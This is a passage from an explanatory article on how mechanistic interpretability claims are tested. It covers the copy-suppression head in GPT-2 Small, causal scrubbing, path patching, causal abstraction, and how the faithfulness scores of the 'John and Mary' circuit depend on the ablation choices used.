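effect explained = 1 − D(kept mechanism) / D(mean ablation)

A score of 100% means that the mechanism alone reproduces the original predictions, and 0% means that keeping it is no better than replacing the head's output with its average.

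In this invented example, removing the head raises the logit of "love" by 1.10. Keeping only copy suppression leaves that logit 0.55 too high.

| | "love" | "war" | Other tokens | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Head mean-ablated | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.117 |
| Only the mechanism kept | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.027 |

The effect explained is 1 − 0.027/0.117, or about 77%.

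For L10H7 on OpenWebText, the mechanism explained 76.9% of the head's effect. The OV restriction alone gave 81.1% and the QK restriction alone gave 95.2%, so most of the shortfall comes from limiting what the head may write. Related words are a likely reason, since the OV restriction removes much of the head's suppression of "prison" when it attends to "prisons". The mechanism explained more, 88.1%, for the 1% of predictions that mean ablation changed most, which is where the head matters most.

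### What is 76.9% a share of?

The score is neither a share of cases nor a share of the head's changes to the logits. In the example, the mechanism supplies only half of the push against "love" but scores 76.9%, because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. A mechanism that supplied a fraction f of every change would score about 1 − (1 − f)², which is 75% when f is one half. So a mechanism can score 76.9% while leaving out almost half of what the head does to the logits.

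The score also depends on the measure. McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation using the change in loss instead of the KL divergence. Copy suppression explained 82% when increases and decreases in loss could cancel out, but 45% when every change counted as positive. The gap is large because L10H7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better. The two measures can also differ because the KL divergence gives little weight to improbable tokens. If the head changes the logit of a correct but improbable token, the loss can change a great deal while the divergence hardly changes.

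A head's measured effect also depends on the baseline. Mean ablation uses the head's overall average output. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) instead estimate the head's average output for each type of token at the destination. A head might always write one vector at "and" and another at "of", whatever came before. It would have a large effect measured against its overall average, but none against the finer baseline. The choice can matter a lot in real models. Early in training, Adler and colleagues could replace every head in three Pythia models with these per-token averages without changing the loss. Copy suppression depends on the earlier text, so it could score quite differently against a baseline that removes everything the head does regardless of that text.

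The score should also be compared with the scores of other heads, not with zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied their restrictions to the other heads in the last three layers, they recovered more than 50% of the effect for many of them, so a score of 60% would have been very weak evidence for copy suppression. L10H7 had the highest score, which supports the claim that copy suppression describes it especially well.

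Finally, the 76.9% covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, not its effects through later components. This omission is small for L10H7, where ablating the direct path raised the average loss by 0.0102, compared with 0.0016 for all the indirect paths. But measuring only the direct effect would miss the main contribution of the previous-token head in an induction circuit, which is to provide information that another head uses.

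### When does the head act?

Copied predictions are often right, so a head that suppressed all of them equally would make the model's predictions much worse. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when copy suppression happens or how strong it is. The 76.9% figure doesn't measure this, because their ablation keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens that pass the filter. If something unknown makes the head attend strongly to "love" in one sentence and weakly in another, the ablated head keeps that difference.

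In a harder test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention from the prediction. For each source token, they used only the part of the residual stream that points in that token's unembedding direction. This recovered just 25% of the effect, even though they left the OV circuit untouched. The score rose to 61% after they included related words and fitted a scale and an offset for each token in the vocabulary, but this added about 100,000 parameters and made the explanation much more complex.

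They also looked at the worst failures of the improved version. In 39 of 57, the head attended most to a capitalised word, far more often than chance would predict. They think these are mostly cases of copy suppression that their method failed to detect, not signs that the head does something else. This is plausible, but it means that something besides the unembedding direction helps determine where the head attends, and nobody has identified it.

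*Case Study*, a review that grades the copy-suppression work against several standards of validity, reaches a similar view. It rates the causal evidence as suggestive, partly because the conditions that activate the head are unknown. It also notes that the head might be doing something broader, such as correcting predictions in general. The review is too harsh in treating copy suppression in other models as untested. McDougall and colleagues found heads that do it in Pythia and Llama 2, though the effect was weaker in the larger models. The review also lists amplifying the heads as an untried experiment, but several groups have amplified L10H7.

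### General or selective suppression?

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model copied the false answer 96% of the time. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, counteracted this copying. Multiplying their attention from the last token to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%.

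Ortu and colleagues describe the two heads as supporting factual recall. They found that the heads do this by lowering the logit of "Google" rather than raising the logit of "Apple", which they noted is consistent with copy suppression. Their experiment does not show whether the heads suppress "Google" because it is false or because the model is about to copy it.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, separated these explanations by making the first sentence true, so that the prompt already contained "Apple". Boosting the heads should then make the true answer less frequent if they suppress copying in general, but not if they selectively suppress false statements. GPT-2 Small did give the true answer less often, less than 90% of the time with the attention multiplied by five and less than 70% with a factor of ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% when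 its equivalent heads were boosted by a factor of ten, and its other answers were mostly "the" or "also".

This is strong evidence against purely selective suppression. Campregher and colleagues also boosted random heads in the same layers on the original prompts and saw little change at up to ten times the normal attention weight, which suggests that the larger weights weren't simply disrupting the model. The experiment doesn't show that the heads suppress true and false statements equally at normal strength, though, because a head could suppress both but suppress false ones somewhat more.

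The reproduction also affects how to interpret the rise to 50%, because accuracy depended on whether the subject contained the true answer. It did in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, such as one asking who makes the "Honda Aviator". With a factor of ten, the model answered 71% of these prompts correctly, but only 23% of the rest. In 45% of the rest, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. A natural explanation is that suppressing the false answer only makes the model give its next candidate, which is more likely to be right when the model can copy it from the subject.

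A second reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), supports this. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and found that, after boosting, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three categories (vehicles, computers and telecoms). Vehicles and computers made up more than half of the dataset, and almost all of their prompts asked which company makes a product. When the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer about half the time without any boosting.

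Suppression is "general" here in the sense that it isn't limited to falsehoods, but it can still vary by topic. Campregher and colleagues found that the heads' contributions varied with the type of answer, such as a place or an organisation, and that some heads in Pythia-6.9B varied much more than those in GPT-2.

### A role is not a reason for forming

Even a complete account of what L10H7 does might not explain why training produced it. McDougall and colleagues suggest that heads like it may form to correct heads in earlier layers that copy too readily, or to keep the model from being overconfident. If the correction theory is right, copying should appear in training before these heads do.

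*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found this order in Pythia models on the name task. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, because several heads were copying the repeated name. The head that later suppresses this name gave it less than 1% of its attention at that stage. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early model, and doing the same in two larger models, recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement from the rest of training. The order fits the correction theory, but the evidence comes from one task and a different head.

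*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a counterexample in a small model that sorts lists. Its suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head, so it doesn't receive that head's output and can't be responding to it. Instead, it seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's effect. Heads that look alike may therefore form for different reasons, and the name "copy suppression" doesn't explain why they formed.

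### What should count as "main"?

A mechanism may be the main explanation of a head even if it accounts for less than half of the head's effect. For example, when head L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B attends to "Monday", it raises the logit of "Tuesday", and it also raises the logit of the next item for numbers, months and letters. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, measured where this head reduces the loss on 128 random passages and found that succession accounted for 38.2% of the reduction. The rest came from other jobs, such as completing acronyms, and from cases that fit no category. Succession is by far the head's largest role, so it seems reasonable to call it the main one, but a description that covered only succession would miss most of what the head does.

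The rule can also be too lenient, since other heads also scored above 50% on the copy-suppression test. L10H7 itself passes on one measure, with 76.9%, but fails on another, with 45%. A threshold is therefore useful only when it is reported with the measure used and the scores of comparable heads.

Another option is to require that a mechanism do better than every rival. If "better" means a higher score, vague hypotheses have an advantage. "L10H7 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to" scores 81.1%, compared with 76.9% for copy suppression, because it doesn't restrict where the head attends. A hypothesis that allowed any behavior at all would score 100%. The comparison is therefore fair only between hypotheses that rule out about the same amount. It also works only if someone has thought of the right rival. On prompts that contain only false statements, selective suppression does as well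 as general suppression, so a researcher who hadn't considered the general version would have accepted the selective one.

A third requirement is that the mechanism hold on the full distribution. This guards against calling L10H7 a head that lowers correct names, which is true only on the name task. But a strict reading would reject copy suppression because the head doesn't reliably suppress "of" or "the". That seems wrong, as models have little reason to copy such words and the exceptions may hardly matter. A looser reading needs some way to weigh exceptions, which again raises the question of shares. The answer also depends on the text. Handling indentation in code could be a head's main role on a dataset full of code but a minor one on news articles, even though its weights are the same.

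Predicting new cases is the most demanding of these criteria, but only if rival explanations predict something different. The idea that L10H7 supports facts correctly predicted that boosting it would produce more true answers. General copy suppression predicted the same thing, so that result could not decide between them, but the prompts with true statements could. Copy suppression also predicts that the heads that make correct names less likely should be the same ones that work against induction, because both behaviours come from one mechanism. Across several families of models, McDougall and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two behaviours among heads that showed both, although other heads in larger models showed only one. Even if a mechanism predicts every new case of a behaviour, that behaviour could make up only 5% of a head's effect, so correct predictions don't show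 how much of the effect the mechanism explains.

The evidence supports the claim that when L10H7 directly changes GPT-2 Small's predictions on ordinary web text, it mostly does so by suppressing words the model was about to repeat from earlier in the text. It is reasonable to call this the head's main role, but not a full explanation, because nobody can yet predict from the text alone how strongly the head will act.

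## How is a proposed mechanism tested by intervention?

McDougall and colleagues built their test of copy suppression for a single head. A general test needs a way to turn any proposed mechanism into changes that should not affect the model's behaviour if the mechanism is correct. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes such a procedure. Redwood wanted a check that depended less on each researcher's judgement of what counts as good evidence.

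The method relies on the fact that any hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some information is irrelevant. Suppose a model reads three numbers and answers whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that component A registers whether the first number is greater than 3, that component B does the same for the second, and that a later component combines the two results. The third number and component C supposedly don't matter. If this is right, two kinds of replacement should be harmless:

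- A component's activation can come from another input on which the component should register the same thing. On the input (5, 6, 7), A can use its activation from (8, 0, 4), because both inputs start with a number greater than 3.
- Anything the hypothesis calls irrelevant can come from any input at all. A can receive its second and third numbers from a random input, and C can run on another.

Causal scrubbing makes all of these replacements at once. It starts at the output and works backwards, picking a random permitted input at each step. In one of Redwood's tests, a single run combined up to 51 inputs. Each component keeps its usual range of values but loses its connection to the current input, except where that connection matters under the hypothesis. The hypothesis passes if the scrubbed model performs as well as the original.

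The usual score is the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_intact)

L_intact is the original model's loss, and L_baseline is its loss when the components under study contribute nothing to the behaviour in question. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means that it raised the average loss to the baseline. Scores can be negative or exceed 100%, so they are not true percentages.

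### Testing the textbook account of induction

Redwood's researchers applied the method to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They measured the loss on ordinary web text, counting only predictions made after tokens for which an induction rule usually does better than a prediction from the current token alone.

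The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213, so the heads normally reduce the loss by 0.053. A hypothesis that lowers the loss to 0.194 recovers about 35% of that reduction.

The textbook account makes a separate claim about each of an induction head's three inputs. Its values and queries should come only from the token embeddings. Its keys should come only from the previous-token head, which should always pass on the token one step back. The researchers first scrubbed one input at a time. Scrubbing the values recovered 90% of the loss, scrubbing the keys 79%, and scrubbing the queries only 51%. Scrubbing all three together recovered 35%.

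They then used the failures to improve the hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Other first-layer heads also contribute | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Matching uses the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads run unaltered | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Three of them act as if attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
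| 5. The previous-token head has some exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Refinement 1 was based on the observation that first-layer heads often attend to the current token. When they do, their output is a predictable transformation of that token, and the induction heads may have learned to read it along with the embedding. Under the new hypothesis, the induction heads could use this output, but the first-layer attention patterns still came from an unrelated text, so the induction heads could not use any information about how those patterns vary.

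Refinement 2 let the induction heads match longer sequences. The name "Dursley", for example, consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the model reaches "urs" for the second time, the "D" before it also matches, which is better evidence that "ley" will follow than a match on "urs" alone.

Three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token caused most of the remaining problem. Their attention patterns depend on where the copies are, so a pattern from another text is a poor substitute. In refinement 3, the researchers stopped scrubbing these heads and the previous-token head. The score rose to 91%, but the hypothesis no longer included a claim about what the four heads do.

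Refinement 4 restored some of that detail. In the first layer, all copies of a token have the same embedding, so attending to several copies should give the same result as attending only to the current one. The researchers kept this simplified output for the queries and scrubbed the difference between it and the real output. They also again scrubbed the previous-token head's pattern, and the score fell to 86%.

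Refinement 5 dealt with places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a", "an" and certain quotation marks. The researchers classified every position as typical or atypical and took the head's attention from another text with the same classification at that position. This raised the total to 89%, the figure given in Redwood's more detailed account. Redwood's main summary gives 86% as the final figure because it leaves out this last refinement.

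In every row, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%, and the measured joint score is 35%. We would expect this if an induction head needs all three inputs and each faulty claim removes a share of the score that the others leave. Claims that look reasonable when tested separately can therefore form a poor explanation together.

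Despite the 35% score, the induction heads do depend on the previous-token head, as the textbook account says, but they also use information that the account leaves out. The score also counts everything these heads contribute on the chosen tokens, so any other functions they have would lower it. The result is for one small model, so induction in large models needs separate evidence.

### Why vague hypotheses score higher

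Refinement 4 scored lower than refinement 3 but was a better explanation. As in the copy-suppression test, vaguer hypotheses have an advantage, here because they allow fewer replacements. The hypothesis "everything in the model matters" allows none, so it scores 100%.

A score of 91% is hard to interpret without knowing what the hypothesis claimed. Researchers may have described nearly everything that matters, or they may have let large parts of the model run as usual.

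A more specific hypothesis can also score higher for the wrong reason. Redwood studied a three-layer model that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has a matching closing one. One of its heads looks for signs of imbalance at every position. The researchers tested a hypothesis about this head by taking its input at each position from a different sequence, and recovered 77% of the loss. When they made the hypothesis more specific by claiming that the separate parts of each input could come from different sequences too, the score rose to 84%, apparently because mixing the parts diluted misleading signs of imbalance.

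The researchers did not accept this as an improvement, because the more specific hypothesis also implies that keeping the parts together is harmless, and doing so brings the score back to 77%. They suggested letting an adversary choose among the permitted replacements, so that a hypothesis can't benefit from a lucky choice.

### A high score that was worse than guessing

The same bracket model shows how much depends on the baseline. The model is almost perfect, with a loss of 0.0003. The researchers set the 0% point by shuffling the correct answers among the sequences, which gave a loss of 4.30. That loss is very high because the model is extremely confident, and the loss function heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

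In their broadest account, two heads check whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and a third checks whether every opening bracket is closed later in the sequence. This account recovered 88% of the loss. The figure rose to 93% when they added that the two counting heads also check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket. The 88% figure had not shown that a check was missing, because most sequences that fail one check also fail another. Their most detailed account, which also described how the heads get their information, recovered 72%.

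That seems respectable, but the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. About 26% of the sequences are balanced, so a program that ignores the brackets and always gives a 26% probability of balance has a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573

On Redwood's scale, this constant guess would recover 87% of the loss. The researchers acknowledged that they should have reported this comparison, but they still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed model's 82% accuracy gives this view some support, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time. The scrubbed model has kept some useful information but assigns far too much probability to its wrong answers. The researchers expected that rescaling its outputs would make it much better than the constant guess.

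One author later wrote that their biggest regret about the project was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. They did not know whether 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with small gaps. They proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

A false hypothesis can also score well because of averaging. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested causal scrubbing on artificial computations whose correct explanations they knew. The method reliably confirmed true hypotheses and could measure how wrong some false ones were, but it did not reject every false one, mainly because changes in loss on different inputs can cancel out. If two texts have losses of 1 and 3, and scrubbing changes these to 3 and 1, the average is still 2 and the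 hypothesis scores 100%, although the scrubbed model behaves quite differently on both texts.

In language models, heads that work against a behaviour make it more likely that mistakes in a hypothesis will offset each other. On the "John and Mary" task, for example, if L10H7 is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the test can disable that head. Disabling it improves the model's performance, which can offset the damage from other mistakes in the hypothesis. Redwood Research warned about such cases in its original account of the test.

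### Path patching: which routes matter?

Path patching requires a less detailed hypothesis, because the researcher specifies only which routes through the model carry the relevant information, not what that information is. The model then runs with those routes receiving a reference text and all other routes receiving a second text. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) generalised the method to any set of routes.

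A model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the residual stream computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route from input to output. A researcher can test the claim that f₁ does not use the output of f₀ by changing only the x inside f₁(f₀(x)). Ablating f₀ entirely would not test this claim, because it would also remove f₀'s direct contribution to the output.

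Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues repeated the induction test on a model of the same design as Redwood's. This time they included all tokens, not only those where induction tends to help. They also took the absolute change in loss at each token before averaging, so that improvements could not cancel damage. The proportion explained is then

1 − (average change with only the proposed routes intact) / (average change with none of the induction heads' routes intact)

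The textbook routes accounted for 28.2%. Adding the contributions of other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, and allowing matches of up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%.

To find out what was still missing, the researchers looked at individual tokens where the patched model differed from the original. The patched model was often worse at predicting tokens that had appeared earlier in the text, whether or not they continued a repeated sequence. The researchers concluded that one of the two heads, in addition to induction, does what they call parroting, copying earlier tokens in proportion to how likely those tokens are to recur in general. Adding the routes that parroting needs brought the proportion explained to 73.5%.

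One of their examples also shows why the absolute value matters. After "Newport Folk … Newport", the original model predicted "Folk" by induction, but the next word was "Jazz". The patched model was worse at induction and so had a lower loss on "Jazz". In a signed average, this lower loss would count in favour of the hypothesis, although the patched model had lost part of the mechanism.

Researchers can test quite precise claims by choosing the second text carefully. In prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", GPT-2 Small usually continues with another number. To find out which heads use the particular number in the prompt, the researchers added noise to the number and gave the result to head 5.6, which lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they gave the head a different number instead, the probability was 88.0%. The head probably helps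 the model recognise that there is a number, not which number it is. The researchers could not have distinguished these roles using noise alone.

Path patching doesn't test what a component computes, so a hypothesis that identifies the right route can pass even if it misdescribes the information carried along it. The method also tests whether the proposed routes are sufficient, but not whether the list is complete. For example, if five identical components decide an answer by majority vote, a hypothesis that includes only three of them gets a perfect score.

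The method has the same problem with baselines as Redwood's bracket test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that even a poor hypothesis can score close to 100% if the model is normally right and very confident. They suggest setting the 0% point at the loss of a uniform guess, or of a guess based on how common each answer is. With a constant guess of this kind as the baseline, Redwood's scores of 93% and 72% would become about 48% and about −113%.

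### Causal abstraction: does the output change as predicted?

In causal scrubbing and path patching, the output should stay the same if the hypothesis is correct. Causal abstraction, which researchers at Stanford adapted from earlier work on causal models, also tests predictions about how the output will change. The researcher writes a simple algorithm and specifies which part of the model stores each of the algorithm's intermediate results. In an interchange intervention, the researcher changes one of these results in both the algorithm and the model, then compares their outputs.

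Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that it first stores the sum of the first two in component S. The researcher runs the model on 1, 2, 3 but replaces the activation of S with its value on 4, 5, 6. In the hypothesized algorithm, this swap changes the first sum from 3 to 9, so the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the model should also output 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the model's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

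Causal scrubbing would instead take S from an input with the same first sum, such as 0, 3, 8. Under the hypothesis, the answer should remain 6. But it will also remain 6 if the model never uses S, so this replacement alone can't reveal the mistake. The interchange intervention can, because the model will answer 6 when the algorithm's answer is 12. A full causal scrub would often catch the error too, by scrambling the other routes that carry the sum, but only if those routes are irrelevant under the hypothesis.

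The two methods rest on much the same idea, according to a comparison in the discussion of Redwood Research's work. Both match a simple computation to parts of the model and swap activations between inputs, and newer versions of causal abstraction also allow several swaps at once. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a limitation of all these tests. Researchers have to work out which hypotheses to test, and they may miss structure in the model if they test the wrong ones.

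### Axioms: do the internal steps match?

A hypothesis can predict a model's answers while being wrong about how the model reaches them. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that the usual versions of causal scrubbing and causal abstraction don't check internal states directly. They propose that a researcher should supply an algorithm divided into the same steps as the model, along with rules for translating the model's activations into the algorithm's terms and back. The explanation is valid if it meets four conditions, each with a small error rate ε:

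1. At every stage, the algorithm run from the start has the same state as the model.
2. Each step of the algorithm gives the same result as the model's step when it starts from the model's actual state.
3. Replacing all of the model's steps up to any stage with the algorithm's steps leaves the answer unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the answer unchanged.

Conditions 1 and 3 are there because errors can build up across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and no two steps are wrong on the same input, the complete explanation could be wrong on half of all inputs even though each step looks accurate on its own.

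Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that solves the logic problem 2-SAT with 99.76% accuracy. The model takes a formula of ten clauses, such as "x or not y", and determines whether any assignment of true and false to the five variables satisfies every clause. Its first layer collects the two parts of each clause. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and the model outputs yes if any of these neurons is active enough.

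The researchers compared two accounts of the neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. Replacing the model's steps with the lists changed its answer on 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the trees. The lists were therefore slightly better judged by outputs alone, but they got the neurons' activity wrong on 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the trees. The activity measure is strict, because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as an error, but it detects a difference that comparing outputs alone would miss.

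The axioms can also distinguish some explanations that the other methods treat as equal. Suppose a component stores 1/x, where x is a positive number, but the hypothesis is that it stores x. Two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so both hypotheses allow the same swaps, and neither causal scrubbing nor interchange intervention accuracy can distinguish them. The axioms can rule out the wrong hypothesis only if the rules for translating activations have to be simple, such as linear functions, because the wrong hypothesis passes if a rule can itself compute 1/x.

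The result therefore depends heavily on the translation rules. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing explanation of a model that adds numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The intermediate results are continuous numbers that can't be expected to match exactly, so the researchers had to decide which values to treat as equal. When they ignored differences that had no effect on later steps, they found no mismatches and put the error rate below 0.04%. When they rounded one intermediate result to a single decimal place, the model and the explanation disagreed on every input. The explanation gives the right answer but does not capture everything in the model's internal state.

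Testing one step at a time can also hide mistakes when a model has parallel parts, because a second component that does the same job can compensate for the first. Causal scrubbing has an advantage here because it can replace both in the same run. Palumbo and colleagues drafted a further axiom that covers every combination of components, but they have no efficient way to check it.

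## How far does a circuit's score depend on the test?

Causal scrubbing tests a claim about what each component computes. Researchers more often test a simpler claim, that a set of components is enough to perform a task. They ablate everything else and measure how much of the performance remains. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-studied example, a circuit of 26 attention heads that completes "John and Mary" sentences in GPT-2 Small.

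### The circuit for "John and Mary"

On prompts that mention Mary and John and then break off just as John gives something to the other person, GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the gap between the two logits averages 3.56. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that directly affect this gap, and then the earlier heads that affect those heads. They took the replacement activations from prompts with the same wording but three unrelated names.

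The resulting circuit rules out the name that occurs twice and copies the other one:

| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | } | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
| Induction | } 9 in all | Use that record at the second "John" to signal that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared |
| Duplicate-token | } | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
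| S-inhibition (S for "subject") | 4 | Attend from the end of the prompt to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend from the end to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through these heads' OV circuits, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. One of the negative name movers is L10H7, the copy-suppression head. The researchers did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left the MLPs running throughout, so every score for this circuit assumes the MLPs work normally.

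Researchers can check one prediction from the circuit without ablation. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, it should make more mistakes when the right name is repeated too. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeats the right name, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

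### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. F(M) is the average logit gap of the whole model, and F(C) is the average gap when only the heads in circuit C run normally and the other heads output their averages over the prompts with three unrelated names.

Faithfulness compares the two. The circuit's gap falls short of the model's by 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

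Completeness asks whether the circuit leaves anything out. A circuit that contains only one of two interchangeable groups of heads can be perfectly faithful, but the omission becomes clear when a researcher removes that group from both the circuit and the model, because the circuit fails and the model still answers. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

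should therefore be small. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to check. The researchers tried random subsets and whole types of heads and found only small differences. But when they built up subsets one step at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original gap. (That this matches the faithfulness score is a coincidence.) The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of this test. The subsets responsible mixed several types of head, and the researchers could not interpret them.

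Minimality tests whether every part of the circuit is necessary. For each head v, there should be some subset K of the circuit such that, once K is removed, removing v as well changes the circuit's performance. Every head passed with a change of at least 1% of the original gap. This standard is lenient because 1% is small and the researchers could choose a different K for each head.

A simpler circuit would have scored better on faithfulness alone. It left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, and differed from the model by only 0.1. Removing random subsets or whole types of heads showed that the simpler circuit was much less complete.

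### One circuit, many scores

The figure of 87% comes from one particular way of running the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed the details one at a time and kept the circuit the same:

| Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate whole heads | Ablate individual connections between components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
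| Use average activations | Use activations from a single other prompt | Lower |
| Ablate according to the token positions in the circuit | Ablate at every position | Lower |
| Compare average logit gaps | Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |
| Average over about seven prompts per sentence template | Average over more prompts | Higher |

The score was also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second.

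A score over 100% means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the model does. This isn't a sign of a better circuit, because the circuit probably lacks something that weakens the effect in the model. Miller and colleagues find such scores worrying because the test that best fits the original hypothesis, which specifies connections and positions, gives a median well over 100%.

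An invented example shows why the order of averaging matters. On one prompt, the model's logit gap is 4 and the circuit's is 3. On another, the model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 1. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, a score of 89%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The percentage can become enormous when the model's gap is close to zero, and a few real prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Even without such outliers, scores varied widely between prompts. The circuit matches the model well on average but not on many individual prompts.

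Some of these choices also change what the circuit has to do. Activations averaged over prompts with three names still contain the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also include the parts that make the model predict a name. In another task, a model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from another prompt instead, it was never right, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer.

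Even a model with a known algorithm has no single correct circuit. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from written programs. In one, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but can omit it under resampling ablation, which leaves the information intact. An earlier comparison of automatic circuit-finding methods had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit even though the methods used resampling, and all of them seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, and had every method search for connections, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

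Published scores are hard to compare because studies test circuits in different ways. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for this work, changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

The choice of test can also reverse the ranking of two circuits of the same size. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made variants of published circuits by swapping some of their parts for others. They compared each original with its variants on a standard faithfulness score and on how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts. For the "John and Mary" circuit, the faithfulness score favoured the circuit that matched the model less often in 4.4% of pairs with resampling ablation,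 3.9% with zero ablation and 33.9% with mean ablation. For a circuit that completes a span of years with a later year, the figures were 1.7%, 55.6% and 1.7%.

The answer test also uses resampling ablation, so it is not a neutral standard. This probably helps explain why resampling did well on both tasks, but not why mean ablation did badly on one task and zero ablation did badly on the other. Geng and colleagues attribute these poor results to the altered inputs that the circuit receives from the ablated parts. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking became correct in 96 of them.

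### How self-repair hides a head's importance

Ablation also changes how the rest of the model behaves. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit gap fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over the copying, and they called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Four of these already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the others did different things, such as copying both names equally. The researchers guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

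Anyone who ranks heads by the effect of removing them may therefore put the backups above the heads they replace. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found this in *Slaying the Hydra*. Patching the backup heads lowered the logit gap by 0.74, while patching the name movers lowered it by only 0.14. The researchers then held some later components at their normal values, so that these could not compensate, and averaged over many combinations of patched and held components. The name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The two rankings measure different things, since the name movers contribute more when the model runs normally but the model can do without them.

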